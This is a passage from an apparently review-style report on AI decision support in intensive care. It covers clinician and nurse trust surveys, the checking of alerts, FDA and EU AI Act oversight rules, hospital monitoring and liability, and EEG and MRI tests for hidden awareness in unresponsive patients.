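Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta, in early 2025. Of these, 39 worked in intensive care, 13 in emergency departments and 5 elsewhere. Twelve were nurses, and most of the others were doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The survey asked whether they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient:

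| Patient | Would trust AI somewhat or strongly | 95% confidence interval | Strongly distrust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% | 63–85% | 2% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% | 35–60% | 7% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% | 32–57% | 12% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% | 32–57% | – |

Trust was significantly higher for stable patients than for each of the other groups, which is good evidence that trust drops once a patient is unstable. The other groups did not differ significantly from one another, so there is no good evidence of a further drop between the ward and the ICU. The figures for strong distrust correspond to one, four and seven people, an increase of six from stable to critically ill patients. Darla and colleagues give no intervals for these figures, but the same formula yields roughly 0.3–9% for stable patients and 6–23% for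 critically ill ones.

Some extra doubt about using AI for critically ill patients may be justified, since Dutta and colleagues found Epic's revised sepsis model less accurate in intensive care than on wards. But the Emory clinicians were not judging a particular product, and 35 of the 57 had never used AI in clinical practice. Darla and colleagues think the extra doubt reflects a belief that decisions about very sick patients need more human judgement. People may also want more certainty when a mistake could kill, even if they expect the software to be equally accurate for all patients.

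Most respondents (79%, confidence interval 67–88%) agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, and only 47% (35–60%) agreed that AI gives reliable insights. The 22 respondents who had used AI at work were more positive, with 17 confident or moderately confident in its recommendations. But 12 of the 22 named lack of trust in the recommendations as a barrier to adoption, so at least seven gave both answers. They may have trusted one tool and not another, or been thinking of their colleagues' doubts.

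Clinicians may trust AI most with easy decisions but want its help most with hard ones. Antibiotic choice was the most popular use in the survey, picked by 41 people, while only 18 picked vasopressors. But when the researchers took five doctors and advanced practitioners through a case of septic shock, they were sceptical about using AI for the first antibiotics and fluids. They were more open to it for the harder, later decisions about further fluids, vasopressors and steroids. Five people are too few to outweigh the survey, but their reasoning makes sense, because hospitals already have protocols for the first hour of sepsis treatment and software has less to add there.

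### How nurses say they check an output

In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven online focus groups with 38 ICU nurses from two hospitals in Istanbul. The groups discussed five invented situations, including one where the AI gave persuasive but misleading advice.

The nurses described checking the software's data first, because a number on the monitor may be wrong. They would then reassess the patient, whose colour, expression and behaviour can reveal things the monitor does not measure. They would decide whether the patient needed what the software suggested, and whether something else was more urgent, only after both checks. One nurse imagined the AI drawing attention to a lesser problem while a patient's blood pressure was borderline. She said she would not let the AI distract her, because the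 patient's circulation could fail in the meantime. Another said that ICU nurses question doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow a machine's advice without questioning it. Some also expected to be blamed if they followed bad advice.

Drudi and colleagues describe a tired doctor who did not look at the patient's skin, an error this routine would have caught. The routine works less well for forecasts, because a nurse who finds nothing wrong cannot tell whether the alert is false or early.

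Checking alerts also takes time, and how much depends on the alert rate. If each check takes five minutes, the 114 alerts in 1,000 patient-days from the earlier example of a ten-bed unit would take nine and a half hours to check, or about 36 minutes for each real deterioration detected. Tuttle and colleagues found 24 false alerts for every true one when they counted every positive score. At that ratio, staff would spend about two hours on checks for each true alert.

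The focus groups cannot show how often nurses would do all this. Of the 38 participants, 35 had rarely or never used AI for problems in the ICU, and nobody watched them work. In a simulation at Imperial, physicians did not look back at the patient or the monitor more often after dangerous advice than after safe advice, though nurses on a unit might behave differently. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, quoted in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, calls relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI "an unreliable safety strategy".

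Like the staff at Emory, the Istanbul nurses trusted AI less where an error would do more harm. They welcomed AI and robots for paperwork, transport and dose calculations, as long as nurses stayed in control. Several objected to robots giving drugs or being alone with a patient. One would not trust AI with children at all, because even a small mistake could be fatal.

### Explanations and familiarity

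Clinicians often ask for the reasons behind a prediction. All 57 people in the Emory survey rated transparency as important or very important, and 45 said that understanding how AI produced its output increased their trust. This demand may weaken with experience, according to *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026), an interview study of seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian ICUs.

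The Australian clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations. One nurse said that advice about which bed to give a patient needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which staff might confuse with chronic lung disease. A senior nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Rahman concludes that explanations help establish trust in a new tool but matter less as clinicians gain expertise and learn from using the tool how helpful it is.

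That is plausible, because new users have little except a tool's reasons to judge it by until they have seen how its alerts turn out. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they did not observe anyone getting used to a system. Eleven of the 14 had used decision support, none of it driven by AI, and the other three worked with paper charts. Only two people mentioned clinical experience as a reason for needing fewer explanations. Seniority is also different from familiarity with a particular tool, since a consultant with thirty years' experience can still be new to the software.

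Evidence of whether a system is useful also accumulates slowly in intensive care. The nurse in the ten-bed example would see a true alert about once every five months. After a year she would be familiar with the system's false alarms but would have seen only two or three true alerts, too few to judge whether it is useful.

The interviews also covered conflicting explanations. Engineers can use several methods to calculate the reasons behind a prediction, and the results sometimes differ. In one case, the software had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. One method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm first, while the other did not rank it in the top three. The clinicians were not very concerned about such differences as long as the alert was accurate. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen accurate alerts. At the bedside, nobody knows in advance which alerts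 are accurate, and an odd explanation might be a useful hint that something is wrong.

Nurses may need explanations of an AI tool's outputs to justify their own actions, even if they no longer need them to trust the tool. According to HIT Consultant, the American Nurses Association regards opaque systems as incompatible with professional accountability and expects nurses to understand how AI systems produce their outputs.

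### What clinicians would like the software to do

Darla and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians, six of them nurses, and showed them pairs of mock alerts. The alerts came from software that suggests switching an infected patient's drip from saline to a fluid closer in composition to blood. Ten of the 11 preferred an alert with buttons to accept or reject the change over an alert that appeared after the software had already changed the order, which the clinician would then have to cancel if they disagreed. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. Seven preferred a fuller explanation with a link to the research.

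These preferences are tentative because the two alerts in a pair could differ in several ways at once, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Several of the researchers were also involved in a trial of the software.

The most popular alert may not be the most effective, a problem Darla and colleagues call the "preference-effectiveness paradox". A busy clinician can easily miss or postpone an optional alert. Leaving out any mention of AI might increase acceptance, but staff would lose information they could use to judge the advice, such as whether it came from a fixed rule or a statistical model.

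In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Transparent and Trustworthy Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2026) asked seven ICU clinicians first how they make decisions and then what software should do. The clinicians drew on a wide range of factors, and found it harder to reach decisions together when patients were complex. Clark and colleagues recommend software that shows its reasoning, adapts to the complexity of the patient and supports human expertise. Adapting to complexity is the hardest of these, because the software in the sepsis experiments also did worst on complex patients.

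### Nurses' objections and the replies

The strongest criticism comes from nurses who already work with AI. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals are introducing AI quickly and haphazardly, often with no guidance on who is responsible for a tool's mistakes. The report is advocacy research that describes nurses' experiences to make a case about the power of AI companies, and it rejects the idea that a tool can be judged on technical performance alone.

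Wells and Park's evidence comes from a narrow group. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that they held focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60. All of them belonged to National Nurses United. Mills Rodrigo writes in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* that this union has opposed current uses of AI earlier and more strongly than other American unions. Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell how common the experiences are. None of the nurses they interviewed had used Oxevision, a camera system for monitoring heart rate and breathing that has its own chapter in the report.

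Many of the complaints concern staffing. Timpani, a scheduling tool that the hospital company HCA built with the data firm Palantir, assigns nurses' shifts in more than 130 hospitals. Nurses said it had scheduled them for six shifts in a row and on days they had asked to have off and, in one case, had left an ICU shift badly understaffed. Timpani does not monitor patients, but its schedules affect whether a nurse is free to check an alert.

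HCA replied that 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable measure of the software. It said that nurse leaders can change or override schedules and that staff get 98% of their shift preferences. But a psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his hospital could alter a schedule. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a separate union survey of 256 Timpani users, in which nurses said that understaffed shifts had become more likely. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless. HCA's 98% figure does not settle the dispute, because a unit could give every nurse the shifts she asked for and still have too few nurses.

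Some evidence on workload comes from outside the union. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 poll of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a commercial polling firm. In the poll, 63% said AI had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55% said they were spending more time checking or correcting its output. But McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that Mercy Health, an American hospital group, cut the time nurses spend on end-of-shift notes by 83%. This is a consultancy's account of one successful project, and nurses could save time on these notes while doing extra work elsewhere.

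Sepsis alerts have drawn similar complaints. In its magazine, National Nurses United objects to the time nurses lose to false warnings, and independent tests found that most alerts from Epic's first model were false. Epic told Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that clinical studies had found better outcomes with its model and that the second version performs better. An independent 2026 comparison by Wong, Currey and colleagues supports the claim about the second version, which did better than the first at all four health systems. Nurses at the University of California say another sepsis model helps them spare low-risk patients a laborious protocol that their emergency department once applied to everyone. A model can reduce work if it replaces a broader routine, but it adds work if staff must respond to it on top of their existing tasks.

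Nurses who check an output also need to be able to reject it. In the Black Book poll, only 38% felt safe overriding AI. In an earlier union survey, reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses at hospitals with automated predictions said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. This is a problem when the hospital uses the score to decide how many nurses a unit needs. For other uses it may not be, because a nurse can still call a doctor about a patient with a low score, and a score that staff could rewrite would no longer be a second opinion. Practice varies between systems. TREWS, for example, let clinicians dismiss its alerts.

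Loss of skill is the objection with the least evidence here. The head of the Massachusetts Nurses Association told Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) that clinicians who encounter AI early in their careers are at higher risk of losing skills, but she gave no data. An ICU physician at Emory thought his or her examination skills were weaker than those of earlier doctors, and those of younger colleagues weaker still. That decline began before bedside AI was common, so AI cannot be its only cause. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare people who lose a tool after long use with people who never had it, as Wang and Baiocchi describe.

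### From stated trust to behaviour

A confidence interval covers only the error from random sampling, and these participants were volunteers. If half of a hospital's staff trust AI, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a questionnaire, two-thirds of the answers will express trust. A larger survey with the same recruitment would give the same wrong figure with a narrower interval. Sceptics might instead be keener to reply, in which case the survey would understate trust. Darla and colleagues recruited through email lists, flyers and word of mouth, so they could not calculate a response rate or compare respondents with other staff.

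People may also have different software in mind when asked about AI. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* describes a 2026 survey of 2,240 American nurses, 44% of whom used AI. Nearly two-thirds used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 13% mentioned clinical decision support. A nurse whose chatbot once invented a drug interaction may say she distrusts AI, but that is weak evidence of how she would respond to a deterioration alert.

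Another difficulty with focus groups is that some answers are more respectable than others. One nurse in Istanbul said "I always feel that I must check everything" in front of several colleagues and a moderator who was also a nurse. Few nurses would admit to that group that they accept an AI output without checking it. She may well check everything, but she may not have time to at four in the morning with two unstable patients.

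To learn whether stated trust predicts reliance, researchers would have to question the same staff about one system before and after they start using it, and compare the answers with a record of what the staff did after each alert. As a first step, Darla and colleagues suggest surveying the Emory clinicians again once the fluid software is in use.

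## Rules and procedures for human oversight

A nurse can reject a bad output only if she has a few minutes to check it, some information about what it is based on, the skill to judge it and the authority to act on her conclusion. Even then, she sees only her own patients. If a system starts to miss sepsis throughout a hospital, each nurse may see one or two missed cases, which could be bad luck. Somebody else has to check the system's results across many patients over months.

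Regulators decide what manufacturers may sell, and European law also places some duties on hospitals. Hospitals have to arrange most of the rest themselves.

### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January that is not legally binding, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

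| | What exempt software does | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Software that detects an abnormal rhythm in a heart tracing |
| 2 | Displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a written scan report | Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings |
| 3 | Supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | A sepsis alarm |
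| 4 | Lets the professional independently review the basis of its advice | Any software for a critical, urgent decision |

Software that analyses repeated blood pressure readings can be a device, because repeated readings can count as a pattern, while a single result counts as medical information. A sepsis alarm is a device even if it uses only items from the patient's record. These examples appear to cover most early warning systems in intensive care. Software that reads an EEG for signs of awareness would also be a device, because it analyses a signal.

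The fourth criterion excludes urgent decisions because of automation bias. The FDA reasons that people rely more on software when they have no time to consider anything else, so a good explanation on the screen does not help them. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), moving it to the fourth changes little in practice, and the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

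FDA's examples give some idea of which software it holds to its device rules. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that uses clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

By the same reasoning, a model that forecasts a coma patient's recovery over six months could escape FDA oversight if it used only the patient's age, examination findings and a radiologist's written report. A model that analyzed the scan itself or gave recommendations directly to relatives would be a device. The exemption therefore depends more on the software's data, users and urgency than on the harm a mistake could do. A wrong forecast that leads doctors to withdraw life support may do more harm than a late sepsis alert.

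To make software's advice reviewable, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language its inputs, its method, the patients in its training data and its test results. The software should also alert the user to missing or corrupted patient data. One of the agency's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases, but its advice is still not reviewable, partly because doctors cannot see which variables influenced a recommendation.

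The agency assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of advice will rely on their own judgement. In the experiments with good and bad advice, explanations did not help clinicians catch errors, which gives that assumption little support. A warning about missing data might work better than a list of influential variables, since it gives the clinician something specific to check.

A system's status as a medical device does not guarantee that it will perform well in a particular hospital either. Drudi and colleagues cite a comparison of seven FDA-cleared systems that screen for diabetic eye disease. The comparison found wide differences in performance and possible safety problems in real clinics.

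### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the manufacturer of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

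Article 26 adds duties for organisations that use such systems, including hospitals. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system endangers health or safety.

Most AI medical devices are classed as high-risk because they need an outside assessment under device law, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Manufacturers had lobbied for a separate route for medical devices, but lawmakers refused.

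These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit assessment from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, set these new dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Many products will stay outside the rules for longer. A system on the market before August 2028 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital that installs an early warning system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. The duties could change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI devices mainly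 through device law.

The Act's "AI literacy" duty, which already applies, has become weaker. Organisations originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures that support it.

Knowing about automation bias also protects clinicians only modestly against it. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians confirmed that they understood what a withheld score meant but still seem to have misread it. A hospital that trains staff about the bias still has to give them the time and information to resist it.

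### From silent testing to the off switch

Reviews of AI in critical care agree on the broad approach. *Understanding artificial intelligence in critical care* calls for rigorous local validation and continuous monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* divides the work into planning, implementation and sustainment, with checkpoints for common problems. The monitoring studies and trials show what hospitals need to do at each stage.

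In silent testing, the hospital runs the software on its own patients without showing staff the output, then compares the predictions with what happened. A small unit may need a long test to measure sensitivity precisely. In the ten-bed unit from the earlier example, 100 days would include about 20 deteriorations. If the software detected 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. After 500 days, with 80 of 100 detected, the range would still be 71% to 87%. Small units can pool their results, but results from ordinary wards should not replace results from intensive care, where Epic's revised sepsis model was less accurate.

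**Setting the threshold.** Staff have to decide how many false alerts they would accept to detect one more deterioration. Drudi and colleagues recommend measures of "net benefit", which include that judgement. In a simple version,

net benefit = deteriorations detected − (false alerts / false alerts that one detection is worth)

The table compares the two thresholds from the ten-bed example over 1,000 patient-days:

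| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations detected | 16 | 12 |
| False alerts | 98 | 49 |
| Net benefit if one detection is worth 10 false alerts | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Net benefit if one detection is worth 20 false alerts | 11.1 | 9.6 |

The lower threshold is better only if one detection is worth more than about 12 false alerts. Bedside nurses should help set that number, because they answer most of the alerts. A hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold, because the four health systems in the test of Epic's revised model needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

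Each alert should go to one person who must answer it within a set time, with a substitute if that person is busy. The kidney alert at Yale appeared to everyone who could place orders for the patient, and it changed few orders. There may have been other reasons for this, but when many people see the same message, each can assume that someone else has dealt with it.

The staff member who responds to an AI output records whether they accepted or rejected it, and briefly why. Reviewers should check a sample of both, because automation bias shows only in the outputs that staff accepted. Managers should not treat a high override rate as poor performance, since that would discourage staff from rejecting bad advice.

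**Checking for declining accuracy.** Software can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. Drudi and colleagues distinguish a change in the patients, such as an older population, from a change in how measurements relate to outcomes. In their example, a model learned to predict kidney injury when doctors mostly gave saline. If the hospital later switches to fluids closer in composition to blood, the model may overestimate the risk.

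A fall in sensitivity takes a long time to detect in a small unit, for the same reason that silent testing takes a long time there. The number of alerts and the share of missing measurements can change within days, so they provide an earlier warning of a problem. The hospital should repeat the silent test after a major software update.

When an early warning system stops running, it produces no alerts, which staff could take to mean that every patient is stable. The screen therefore has to show clearly when the software is down. Staff also need another way to detect deterioration, such as a bedside score they calculate by hand, and enough practice to use it.

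The hospital should decide in advance who can suspend the system, including at night, and which results would require it. Poor accuracy should not be the only trigger. The kidney alert was correct almost every time, yet more patients in the alert group died at two of the six hospitals. A committee that reviewed only false alerts would have seen no reason to suspend it.

These tasks need someone permanently responsible for them, because the people who install a system often move on to other work. Duke University's medical school has an office that oversees decision support algorithms, and *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) has a co-author who works there.

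### IMPACT and the quality of generated text

Language models need a different kind of check, because a paragraph of text has no sensitivity or threshold. Regulators may not provide that check, since the FDA includes patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can qualify for its exemption.

Yeh, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care*, propose a checklist for judging AI advice in intensive care. The name stands for its six domains:

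| Domain | What a reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Integration | Clear goals that fit this patient and the evidence |
| Mastery | Sound reasoning, honesty about uncertainty, ethical standards |
| Precision | Accurate, current, specific and unbiased content |
| Applicability | Steps that staff can carry out in this unit |
| Comprehensiveness | The whole clinical picture, including harms and the patient's values |
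| Timeliness | Urgent problems first, with suitable times for reassessment |

The researchers started with 24 more detailed items and asked 42 experts which were necessary. They measured agreement with the content validity ratio, which is 0 when half the voters call an item necessary and 1 when all of them do. An item needed 30 votes to stay, which is a ratio of 0.43. Twenty-one items passed, with an average ratio of 0.71. Only accuracy of content had unanimous support. An item on planning the next step missed the cutoff by one vote.

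The vote shows what these experts consider important, but they were not a broad group. Of the 42 voters, 25 were from Taiwan, and only three of the 58 people who reviewed the draft were ICU nurses. No patients or relatives took part. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) had called for a "social contract" for AI in health care that includes representatives of patients and society.

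Yeh and colleagues also describe an unpublished test in which eight clinicians used the framework to score AI-written reports on ICU patients. The clinicians' scores agreed well (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, reviewers who agree can all miss the same error, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when the AI advice scores well.

The framework is meant to assess clinical advice, so a hospital that used it for handover summaries would also need reviewers to read the patient's chart. Only the chart would show them that a summary had left out an important event, because the summary could still be clear, consistent and accurate in every sentence.

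### Who may be liable

Drudi and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the clinician, the hospital or the developer is liable when an AI error harms a patient, and that this deters hospitals from adopting the technology. The details vary between countries. In general, courts judge clinicians by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation, so neither following nor rejecting the software settles the matter. Several parties may share liability:

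| What happened | Clinician | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | Would a competent colleague have noticed the error? | Did it test the system and leave staff time to check? | Was the software defective, or its warnings inadequate? |
| Overrode right advice | Was there a sound clinical reason? | Had excessive false alerts made rejection routine? | Did the alert give enough information to act on? |
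| Nobody answered a correct alert | Was this person responsible for answering? | Had it named a responder and a substitute? | Did the alert reach the screen as designed? |

Hindsight makes it hard to judge a nurse fairly when she has dismissed a true alert. To her, it looked just like the many false ones, but a court that sees only the alert before a patient's death may think she ignored an obvious warning. The hospital's records of how often the system was wrong would put her decision in context, so staff have a reason to want those records kept.

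Fear of blame can also distort care. If clinicians expect more blame for overriding a correct alert than for following a wrong one, they will tend to follow alerts even when they have good reason to doubt them. In response to a sepsis alert, for example, they could give antibiotics to patients who do not need them.

### Does a human in the loop have real control?

Critics object that putting a person "in the loop" can protect the manufacturer and the hospital more than the patient. Drudi and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" because the clinician absorbs the blame for a failure that may have begun with a flawed algorithm, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

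The FDA exemption partly supports this objection. Software qualifies partly because a health professional can review its advice and is not meant to rely mainly on it. If the advice proves wrong, the manufacturer could cite the documentation provided for that review as evidence that the professional should have noticed the error.

A clinician's ability to notice an AI error depends on the type of output. Doctors can usually recognise an extreme dose of noradrenaline, as the physicians in the Imperial simulation mostly did, so holding them partly responsible in such cases is reasonable and may encourage care. Nurses have much less control over a forecast, because they cannot check it by looking at the patient, and even less if hospital rules require them to start treatment after every alert.

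A hospital can test how much control its staff have by comparing how often they reject wrong outputs and right ones. At Imperial, staff rejected 83% of wrong outputs and 29% of right ones, so they could tell them apart, though imperfectly. If staff on a unit rejected 10% of both, their review would add nothing to safety, even though a clinician had approved every output that was used. The hospital would then have to give staff more time or better information, or change how it uses the system.

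Some outputs will remain impossible to check at the bedside. Protection against errors in those outputs has to come from testing, thresholds and monitoring, which the manufacturer and the hospital control. It would be unfair to hold the nurse responsible for an error that only the manufacturer or the hospital could have found.

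## Tests for hidden awareness in unresponsive patients

Doctors normally judge awareness by asking the patient to do something, such as squeeze a hand, and watching for a response. Researchers use a standard version of this examination, the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. A patient may fail to respond because they are unaware or because the injury stops the brain's commands from reaching the muscles. EEG and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) tests therefore look for brain activity that shows the patient is trying to respond.

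### From a spoken command to a verdict

The patient hears an instruction such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and, 15 to 30 seconds later, an instruction to stop, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Study detects ‘hidden consciousness’ in brain injury patients* (2024). The pair of commands repeats for several minutes. Some versions ask the patient to try to move the hand instead of imagining it. A patient who understands will imagine or attempt the movement after the first command and rest after the second, even if the hand stays still.

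Electrodes on the scalp record throughout, and a computer marks the moment of each command. Staff remove stretches spoiled by artefacts, which are signals that don't come from the brain, such as those caused by a blink or a loose wire. Software then cuts the recording into short segments and labels each one "move" or "rest", depending on the latest command.

The brain's electrical activity contains rhythms of different speeds, and trying to move a hand usually changes the strength of some of them. For each segment, the software measures how strong each rhythm is at each electrode, and these measurements are called features. With 20 electrodes and four ranges of speed, for example, each segment becomes a list of 80 numbers.

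Researchers next use machine learning. They train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on part of the recording so that it learns how the numbers in the "move" segments differ from those in the "rest" segments. Then they have it label another part. It might label 65% of the new segments correctly, when guessing would get about half right.

With only a few minutes of recording, the classifier could reach 65% accuracy by luck. To check, researchers shuffle the labels at random and repeat the training and testing, perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffled labels have no connection with the commands, so these runs show how well the classifier can do by chance. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs reach 65%, the probability of doing that well by chance is about 1%. That is below the usual limit of 5%, so the test result counts as positive.

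The test can also work without machine learning. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), a study at six research centres, describes two kinds of EEG analysis, a machine-learning classifier and a direct statistical comparison of the rhythms at each electrode. A classifier can combine many small differences, and researchers don't need to specify beforehand which pattern to look for. That helps when an injury has altered the brain's rhythms, but it also lets the classifier learn from differences unrelated to the patient's intentions.

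Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. It locates the activity more precisely than EEG, but its signal lags by several seconds. Researchers choose the brain regions in advance and check whether activity there passes a fixed statistical threshold. The patient has to be moved to the scanner, lie flat and have no magnetic metal in the body, which rules out many people in intensive care. Staff can bring EEG equipment to the bed, so they can repeat the test more easily.

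The first tests for hidden awareness used MRI. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) traces the first evidence to 2006, when a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state was asked to imagine playing tennis and her brain activity resembled that of healthy people. In a later study of 54 patients with disorders of consciousness, five passed the same kind of test, including two who had seemed to be in a vegetative state.

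### How many unresponsive patients pass

In 2019, the neurologist Jan Claassen and his team at Columbia University brought the EEG test into acute care, using standard EEG equipment and machine learning to study 104 unresponsive patients with recent brain injuries. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) reports that 15% showed signs of hidden awareness and that doctors had previously documented only a few such cases in critical care. *Hidden Consciousness Detected with EEG Predicts Recovery of Unresponsive Patients* reports a similar share in the team's follow-up study, 27 of 193 patients (14%). Those 27 recovered faster and more often than the others.

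Bodien and colleagues combined records of 353 adults with disorders of consciousness, collected between 2006 and 2023. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) passed an EEG or MRI test. The other 112 patients did respond to commands or could speak intelligibly, yet only 43 (38%) passed.

| Patients | No visible response to commands: passed | Visible response to commands: passed |
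|---|---|---|
| All | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| MRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| Both EEG and MRI | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| Within 28 days of injury | 12 of 72 (17%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Injury from an accident or other trauma | 39 of 108 (36%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cardiac arrest or lack of oxygen | 4 of 45 (9%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

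The well-known figure of one in four is probably too high for intensive care. Half of the 353 patients had been injured at least 7.9 months before their assessment, so they had survived the early weeks and reached a specialised centre. Among unresponsive patients tested within 28 days, 17% passed, which is close to the Columbia results.

The share of patients who passed ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. The centres recruited different patients and used different tasks and analyses, so a hospital cannot assume that a quarter of its unresponsive patients have hidden awareness.

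Patients who had both the EEG and MRI tests were much more likely to pass, partly because they needed to pass only one. A second test makes it more likely that an aware patient is detected, but also that an unaware patient passes by accident. EEG and MRI agreed little better than chance about which patients passed. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between the tests or that the two methods may measure different things.

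It is especially useful when EEG and MRI agree in a single patient. Eye movements or electrical noise could cause a false positive from an EEG classifier, but they would be unlikely to also produce the expected pattern of blood oxygen on MRI. A 2026 report describes a comatose woman who was positive on both tests, though one case cannot show how often they will agree.

### What a negative result means

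The 38% figure matters most for interpreting a negative test, because 69 of those 112 patients failed even though they had shown that they could follow a command or speak. If unresponsive patients who can follow commands do no better, the test misses most of them.

Suppose that 40% of a group of unresponsive patients can follow commands covertly. Take the test's sensitivity as 38%, from the six-centre study, and assume a specificity of 95%. Among 1,000 patients, the results would be:

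| | Can follow commands | Cannot follow commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 152 | 30 | 182 |
| Negative test | 248 | 570 | 818 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Of the 818 patients who test negative, 248 (about 30%) can still follow commands. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a patient can follow commands only from 40% to 30%. A positive result changes that probability much more, raising it to about 84% (152 of 182 patients).

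Both probabilities depend on the assumed 40%, which nobody has measured:

| Share who can follow commands before the test | Probability after a negative test | Probability after a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 46% |
| 40% | 30% | 84% |
| 60% | 49% | 92% |

In a group where hidden awareness is rare, a patient who tests negative is unlikely to be aware, but mainly because awareness was already unlikely before the test. Most positive results in that group would also be wrong.

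The sensitivity is also uncertain. Among patients who had only the EEG test, it was 22%, an estimate based on just 37 people. If we again assume that 40% of patients can follow commands before testing, 35% of those with a negative result would still be able to. Patients with visible responses may also differ from patients with hidden awareness in how well they concentrate or how their injury has changed their EEG.

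An aware patient might fail these tests for several reasons. The tasks require attention and short-term memory for minutes, whereas squeezing a hand takes a moment. A patient may be asleep, sedated, deaf or unable to understand speech after damage to the brain's language areas. Healthy people sometimes fail too. In the small groups of them that the six centres tested beforehand, 70% to 100% passed. The centres also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, which made false negatives more likely.

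A report of a negative test should therefore state that the test found no evidence of command-following, not that the patient is unaware. Clinicians could easily confuse the two, as they seem to have done with withheld scores in the respiratory failure experiment. Here, this mistake could contribute to withdrawing life support from a patient who can hear the decision being discussed.

### Controlling a tone

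In October 2026, Claassen's team published a study in the journal *Brain* in which patients could hear the effect of their own brain activity. The system is a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands for a computer. It uses ordinary EEG electrodes and needs no surgery.

The patient wears headphones and hears a series of beeps. According to Arab 48's *بدون جراحة* (2026), a voice asks the patient to speed up the beeps by repeatedly trying to open and close the right hand, and to slow them down by no longer trying. A bedside computer analyses the EEG as it arrives and adjusts the beeps. The voice encourages patients who are nearing the target and congratulates them when they reach it.

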